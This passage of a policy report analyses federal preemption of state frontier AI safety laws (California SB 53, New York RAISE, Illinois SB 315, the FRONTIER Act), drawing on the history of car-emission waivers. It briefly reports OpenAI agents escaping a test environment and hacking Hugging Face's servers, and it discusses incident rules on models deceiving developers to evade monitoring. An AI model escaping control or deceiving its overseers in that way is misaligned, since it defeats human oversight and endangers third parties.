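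The EPA has appealed to the D.C. Circuit, arguing that Howell intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republican senators supported the appeal in November, accusing Howell of taking over Congress's power to run its own procedures despite the CRA's express bar on judicial review. California has asked Howell for a final ruling that voids the EPA's actions (Chiem 2026, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*).

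Ann Carlson, who had defended California's special role in 2009, wrote in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers* that she expected Howell's reasoning for the injunction to help the states in the older case. But she thought judges would be more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency's decision. The resolution on ships could test that reluctance if the president signs it. Courts may then have to decide whether it is valid, given that a judge had already blocked the reclassification that made the fast procedure available.

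### The end of the endangerment finding

In February 2026 the EPA also announced the repeal of its 2009 endangerment finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Federal greenhouse-gas limits for cars depended on that finding. When the EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, it cited Congress's cancellation of the three California waivers as part of its justification, according to Jones Day. States and cities have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. In October the court refused a group of young people's request to suspend the repeal during the litigation (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*).

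The repeal does not cancel any waiver. With no federal limits on greenhouse gases, California can also easily find that its standards are as protective as the federal ones. But the repeal could give the EPA a new reason to refuse or withdraw a waiver. California's standards must be consistent with section 202(a), the provision that authorizes federal vehicle standards, and the EPA now says that provision gives it no power to address climate change. An Administrator could therefore argue that state limits on greenhouse gases are inconsistent with section 202(a).

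If the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases from cars, as the EPA contends, states could argue that it does not preempt their own limits on those gases either, and that they therefore need no waiver. The EPA maintains that section 209(a) preempts any state standard relating to emissions from new vehicles, whether or not a federal standard exists. If the courts accept both of the EPA's positions and California loses its remaining waivers, neither federal nor state law will limit greenhouse-gas emissions from new cars.

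## 2024–2026: State frontier AI laws and their clauses on federal standards

Congress has not yet set safety standards for frontier developers, so states are writing the first rules, as California did for cars in 1959. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Each law lets developers follow a later federal standard in place of some state requirements, if the state accepts that standard.

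### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest ones might give the public a false sense of security.

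Newsom turned to a group of experts, whose report proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The evidence is also meant to help lawmakers write better rules later.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it also excludes the smaller models that Newsom had worried about, but it requires much less of the developers it covers.

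### What the three laws require

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use nearly the same definitions.

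All three laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

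A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

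None of the laws specifies how much risk is acceptable. A company could comply by setting a lax threshold, publishing it and keeping to it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The table shows the main differences.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
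|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
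| Statement of ownership filed with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, frameworks and audits |

New York's law resembles California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it to. She signed the original bill but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

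New York was free to copy California's law in part, unlike states that adopt California's car standards. A company that sells the same model everywhere will probably follow New York's 72-hour reporting deadline nationwide from January 2027, since a report that meets it will also meet California's deadline. New York's financial regulator, which administers the RAISE Act, can also require further reports, so the two laws' requirements may diverge. California and Illinois have barred their cities and counties from adding their own rules, which spares developers from differing local rules within each state.

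Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and check whether it substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, which include following its own framework. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether that framework is strict enough. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company and can see unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

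Only large developers face the penalties in the table. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish some information about new models, but the penalty provisions don't cover them. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of that, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

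### Enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws already in force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was partly about whether the model was autonomous enough to need those safeguards, and that the group argued OpenAI could not prove the model wasn't. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. But a company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely, which makes violations harder to prove.

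California's largest case against a frontier developer apparently relies on older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta's office contends that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

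Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Neither that article nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

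The wording of SB 53 suggests why older laws may be more useful here. An attack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage counts as a "critical safety incident" only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 also provides only for a fine, while Bonta is seeking a court order and OpenAI's profits. The act preserves other legal remedies, so he can use both it and the older laws. If Congress displaced only state rules written specifically for AI, suits like this one could continue.

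### How the equivalence clauses work

Each of the three laws contains an equivalence clause, under which a developer can comply by following a federal standard that the state has accepted. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the same basic procedure in all three:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.
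2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the agency. It can withdraw the declaration later.
3. From then on, the developer meets the state requirement by meeting the federal one. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

Suppose a federal rule requires developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours, and California accepts compliance with it in place of its own 15-day reporting requirement. A developer that chooses the federal rule no longer has to file a separate report in California. But if it reports an incident after 60 hours, it violates California law as well as the federal rule, even though it reported within California's 15 days.

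Because the clauses include guidance documents, a state can also make a voluntary federal standard binding on developers that choose it. For example, if a federal agency recommended reporting within 48 hours, a developer could ignore the recommendation without breaking federal law. But if a state accepted it in place of its own rule and the developer declared that it would follow the recommendation, the state could penalize the developer for missing the 48-hour deadline.

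Under the equivalence clauses, state officials decide whether a federal standard qualifies, whereas for cars the EPA reviews California's standards. The state officials have no deadline, and in California and New York they don't have to designate any federal standard. The state rule applies until they do. If the federal government later weakens a designated standard so that it no longer qualifies, California and New York must withdraw the designation, and the state rule applies again without a new law. California's greenhouse-gas limits for cars once served as a similar fallback.

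Illinois's clause covers more than California's and New York's, but its conditions are harder for a federal standard to meet. In California and New York, the federal standard must match the state's rules on incident reporting and be intended to address catastrophic risk. In Illinois, it must also address that risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state law and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal rule that dealt only with incident reports could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

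The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, would have let developers comply more easily, either by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. It would also have protected developers that met its requirements from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

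States could also disagree about the same federal deadline. A draft federal bill circulated in June 2026 would have given developers 15 days to report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That matches California's deadline but is much longer than New York's and Illinois's. Even California might have rejected the draft's reporting rules, because they left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

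A state that accepts a federal standard could lose information about incidents. New York requires developers that use a federal standard to send the state a copy of each incident report when they send it to the federal government. California's law has no such requirement, so its officials might have to rely on federal officials to share the reports.

No state appears to have accepted a federal standard yet. Congress has not passed one, and the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January. A White House order in June 2026 set up a voluntary program for developers to share models with the government before release, but the program is for national security and cybersecurity assessments and probably would not replace incident reporting.

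### Would the clauses protect state laws from preemption?

If Congress passes a frontier AI law without a preemption clause, developers could still argue that it implicitly displaces state laws. Morrison Foerster thinks the equivalence clauses weaken that argument. A developer would struggle to show that a state had obstructed the federal plan if the state let it comply by following the federal rules. The clauses matter less for direct conflicts, where a developer cannot obey both laws, but these are as unlikely here as they are with pollution limits.

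This defense is strongest once a state has accepted the federal standard. If state officials refuse or never decide, developers must follow both sets of rules and can still argue that the state's rules are an obstacle to federal law. The clauses would also fail if a court found that Congress had taken over the whole field. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking federal alien-registration rules because Congress had taken over that field. State penalties for breaking a federal AI standard could fail for the same reason.

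The clauses would not protect the state laws if Congress expressly voided them, as some federal proposals would do. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses might still influence whether Congress chooses express preemption, since they offer another way to reduce duplicate rules. Developers may not be satisfied with that, because officials in three states, and perhaps more later, would have to agree that the same federal standard was strict enough.

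### Connecticut and Utah

Connecticut also enacted an AI law in 2026, SB 5, but Morrison Foerster counted Illinois as only the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 5 requires companies that give notice of a mass layoff to tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoff is related to their use of AI.

Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, failed after the White House intervened. It covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), these larger developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill would also have given whistleblowers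 a right to sue. Unlike the three enacted laws, it would have required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and were likely to be used by minors.

A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. The letter could not override a state law, but it helped persuade a Republican legislature not to pass the bill. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

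## 2025–2026: From a proposed ban on state AI laws to a proposed federal floor

The White House helped stop Utah's bill with a letter, but only Congress or a court can override a law that a state has already passed. The Trump administration has turned to both. The first proposals in Congress would have removed state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. By late November 2026, a sponsor of the leading House bill was rewriting it as a federal floor.

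### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" that had "entered into interstate commerce". *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) called the ban unprecedented because it covered a very broad category of state law and offered no replacement.

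Congress had removed both federal and state regulation before, in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, but only for rates, routes and services. States kept their laws on airport zoning, damaged luggage and pilots' licenses. Bullock also imagined a similar ban in the early days of electricity, which would have left the federal government licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

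In the Senate, the moratorium's supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", shortened it to five years and exempted generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other product. They also limited the pause to states that accepted new money from a federal broadband program, so a state could have kept its AI laws by turning the money down. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the provision.

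Republicans tried again in November. President Trump asked them to put a ban in the must-pass annual defense bill "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The sponsors had not published any text as of November 24, according to Bullock. The attempt failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

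Bullock thought the failures had changed what a future ban would need. Outside the budget process, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to end a filibuster, and Democrats were unlikely to give up state laws without federal rules in return.

### What the executive branch tried alone

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money not meant for building networks. The Commerce Department was to list the onerous laws.

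The order does not void any state law. Under *Hencely*, preemption must rest on the Constitution or a valid federal statute, so the task force must persuade a judge that one of these already overrides the state law it is challenging. The broadband condition instead puts pressure on states. It resembles the one the Senate had voted down five months earlier, except that the executive branch now decides which laws are too onerous.

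Colorado might have provided the first court test of how far existing federal law overrides state AI laws. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with bias in automated decisions. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a less demanding replacement that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have encouraged Colorado to retreat, but the 2024 act was controversial in its own right.

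On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts do not have to agree. In *Durnell*, an express preemption clause backed up the EPA's decision, whereas the FTC enforces a much more general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. That ban would conflict with a state law that forced companies to deceive their customers, but not with one that makes them publish a safety plan or report an incident, so the FTC's theory poses little threat to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

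The administration also asked Congress for a statute. Its legislative framework of March 20, 2026 called for preempting state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" or "act contrary to the United States' national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers, along with their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the framework opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. The wording would have needed considerable work to serve as a statute, because a court would have trouble applying a test of global dominance to an incident-reporting deadline.

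Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Its stated goal was one federal rulebook, but its savings clause might have left many state rules on transparency and bias audits in place, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

### June 2026: the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him.

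The draft required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to meet duties like those in the three state laws. It also required licensed private organizations to review these companies' safety practices. In exchange, it barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would have kept their generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and rules on what happens after a company deploys a model.

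The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explained that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules, an arrangement Trahan's office compared to the Clean Air Act. The comparison fits only the enforcement, because the Clean Air Act also lets states set stricter limits for power plants, and the draft would not have let them do the same for model developers.

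Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing the three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to use the clause in court against many kinds of state law. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

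OpenAI published its own proposal the same week. Under the plan, which it called "reverse federalism," Congress would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then preempt the states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also wanted a national strategy covering computing power, biological threats and cybersecurity, and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

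Federal regulators also borrowed from California when they wrote the first national car emission standards, but Congress let the state keep setting stricter ones under a waiver. OpenAI's plan would draw on the states' early AI laws but prevent states from experimenting further.

### How much does "specifically regulating" cover?

Bullock thought the June draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but he opposed passing it because he considered its preemption clause sweeping.

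No existing federal statute preempts state laws "specifically regulating" a subject, so courts would have had no direct precedent. Bullock considered the phrase narrower than "relating to", which can void a state law that merely has some connection with the subject. But he considered it broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on junk email, which voids a state law only if it names the subject in its text. Courts would therefore probably look at what a state law does as well as what it says.

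Bullock's main example was the 2012 slaughterhouse case. California had banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouse operations. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and was void. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots might be void if the only realistic way for companies to comply was to train their models differently. Bullock listed laws in Texas and Colorado that the draft would almost certainly preempt, and thought that child-safety rules for chatbots, such as Idaho's, might also be at risk.

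*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on the blog Out of Control, argued that Bullock had overlooked the word "model". The draft defined a model as the set of numerical weights that training produces. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, while most state AI laws regulate AI products, which companies and hobbyists build by the hundreds of thousands every year. The draft also expressly preserved state laws on the "distribution, offering, or use" of any product containing a model.

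On this reading, the draft would not reach Idaho's law, because a chatbot company can comply through warnings, parental controls and filters without retraining a model, and many such companies don't train their own models. Texas's law bars penalties for a system that nobody has deployed. The reply accepted that the draft would reach the three frontier laws, parts of California's training-data law and some of its privacy regulations.

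The reply is more convincing about laws already in force. The slaughterhouse case also helps Bullock less than it seems to, because the draft expressly preserved state rules on offering AI products. But his larger concern was the laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, as models became more dangerous. Under the draft, development included "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether a model is safe enough to release. On both readings, the draft would have voided a state law requiring every developer to test, before releasing a model, whether it could help with biological weapons.

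Bullock suggested a compromise in which Congress would displace state rules only on transparency, audits and incident reports, in return for federal rules on the same subjects. The sponsors' next bill came close to this.

### The FRONTIER Act: who it covers and what they must do

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On July 23, 2026, they introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill divides developers into three tiers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

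| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report the risks of using its models internally; register and disclose its owners |
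| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI | Retain a licensed organization to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The state laws base their main duties on revenue alone, so they can miss a well-funded company with little revenue. A developer that earned $100 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold but into the bill's middle tier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if developers found ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the act to cover those models.

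The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whose contents the state laws mostly leave to the companies. Bullock cited xAI as an example of the problem, because it complies with California's law by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days in the June draft. They would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. It also restores a category that the June draft left out, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of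 its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). She was apparently referring to OpenAI's agents, whose escape might not have counted as an incident under California's narrower definition.

Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and each day of a violation would count separately. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and could sue to enforce the act, but a federal suit over the same violation would pause theirs.

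### Two kinds of auditor

Like the audit in Illinois's law, the yearly audit for large developers would not require the auditor to judge whether the company's framework is strict enough. The largest developers would also need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge their framework and other safety measures.

The bill requires these organizations to test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose an organization expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence, so the result will often depend on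 the organization's assumptions.

The organization would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the organization would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough.

Bullock had complained that the June draft didn't clearly make companies act on an auditor's advice. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this. Its penalty provision covers a company that fails to hire a verification organization, withholds records or doesn't respond to a report, but not one that responds and then declines to make the recommended changes. The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for frameworks to press such a company to act. If the danger were imminent, the verification organization would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of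 Commerce.

Developers would choose and pay the organizations that judge them, which gives an organization a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke the license of an organization that approves inadequate safety measures, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The threat of losing the license would be the main check on leniency, because the bill protects licensed organizations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

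### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond the fines in the state laws. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
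2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

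A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It generally could not challenge a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause reads like a response to the administration's use of export controls on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. The only practical way for Anthropic to comply was to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticized the administration's decision as improvised, possibly unlawful and made without due process. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act just as quickly,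 but with deadlines, written reasons and judicial review.

### Section 9: what states could no longer do

Section 9 forbids states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or the reporting of safety incidents. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' AI.

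The new bill's preemption of state law is much narrower than the June draft's. California's law on training data would probably survive, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections probably would too, which matters because the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized that omission and the preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

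The bar in section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have ended after three years, so it is stronger in that respect. Section 9 also does not provide for waivers, which makes it a federal ceiling within its three subjects.

The July bill's wording leaves some doubt about which state laws it would displace. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but the bill does not name them. "New" obligations could mean those a state creates after the act passes, which would let California keep enforcing SB 53, or they could mean any obligations beyond the federal ones. The summary supports the second reading, as does the bill's ban on enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, but developers and states would probably have to litigate the question.

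Section 9 may also leave states free to do more than its sponsors intended. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down. Neither duty concerns disclosure, audits or incident reports, so a state that passed such a law could argue that section 9 doesn't preempt it, even though it requires far more of developers than the disclosure rules that section 9 does preempt. Developers would answer that the law interferes with the federal plan, including the Secretary's power to halt a model.

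Another weakness of the bill as introduced is that the state duties could end months before the federal ones begin. Section 9 would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports.

### November 2026: Trahan's floor

When the sponsors introduced the bill, they presented uniformity as one of its main benefits. Obernolte spoke of "clear rules of the road" and Trahan of "a single, clear national standard". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork", much as carmakers in the 1960s had warned of fifty-one sets of rules.

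On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaces section 9's bar with what the summary calls "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal act would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of November 29, Trahan had not released the full text. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

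The change would preserve many state rules that the July bill would void. If federal law requires incident reports within 72 hours and a state requires them within 48, the July bill would void the state's deadline and the revised bill would keep it. Either version would void California's 15-day deadline.

The two published descriptions differ on state rules that match the federal ones. Politico reported that the revision would preempt only less stringent laws, so New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force alongside an identical federal one. But if the bill saves only more protective laws, an identical state deadline might be preempted. This matters for enforcement because a state that loses its own rule can sue only under the federal act. The bill will also have to specify who decides which laws are more protective, as the medical and financial privacy statutes do in different ways.

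Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. He accepted federal audits and reporting duties in return for a single national standard, but the revision keeps those duties and lets states add to them.

Industry groups want the single standard too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and it depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Very few of the 131 that states enacted in 2025 deal with frontier safety, so the estimate is of little use for judging what a floor for frontier developers would cost.

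### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will take control of both in January 2027. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to committee in July. If the current Congress ends without passing it, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

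A floor has better prospects in the new House, but Democrats in the Senate will still need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and the president can veto the bill. In his framework, Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard that overrides state laws, whereas a floor would leave stricter state laws in place. Republicans who want uniform rules therefore still have bargaining power.

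Some Democrats want to go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. Its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from the first day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

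States may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and no federal statute yet prevents those states from passing their own frontier AI laws.

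## December 2026: How each arrangement would work for frontier AI safety rules

If Congress passes a frontier AI act in 2027, a state that wants something stricter will need to know whether its own rule still binds. The answer depends on the arrangement Congress chooses. To compare them, assume that Congress enacts the duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act but replaces section 9, its clause on state law, with each arrangement in turn. Four invented state rules can then test each one:

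- The audit rule makes large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every six months. The federal act requires an audit every year.
- The coverage rule applies the duties of large developers to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if it spent only $300 million on AI over three years. In the federal act, these duties start at $1 billion.
- The release limit bans developers from offering residents any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The federal act has no numerical limit.
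- The mixed package requires incident reports within 48 hours instead of 72, but an audit only every two years.

Section 9 as introduced would void all of these except probably the release limit, which does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. It bars state duties on AI developers of any size, so a company that had spent $300 million would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor under either federal or state law.

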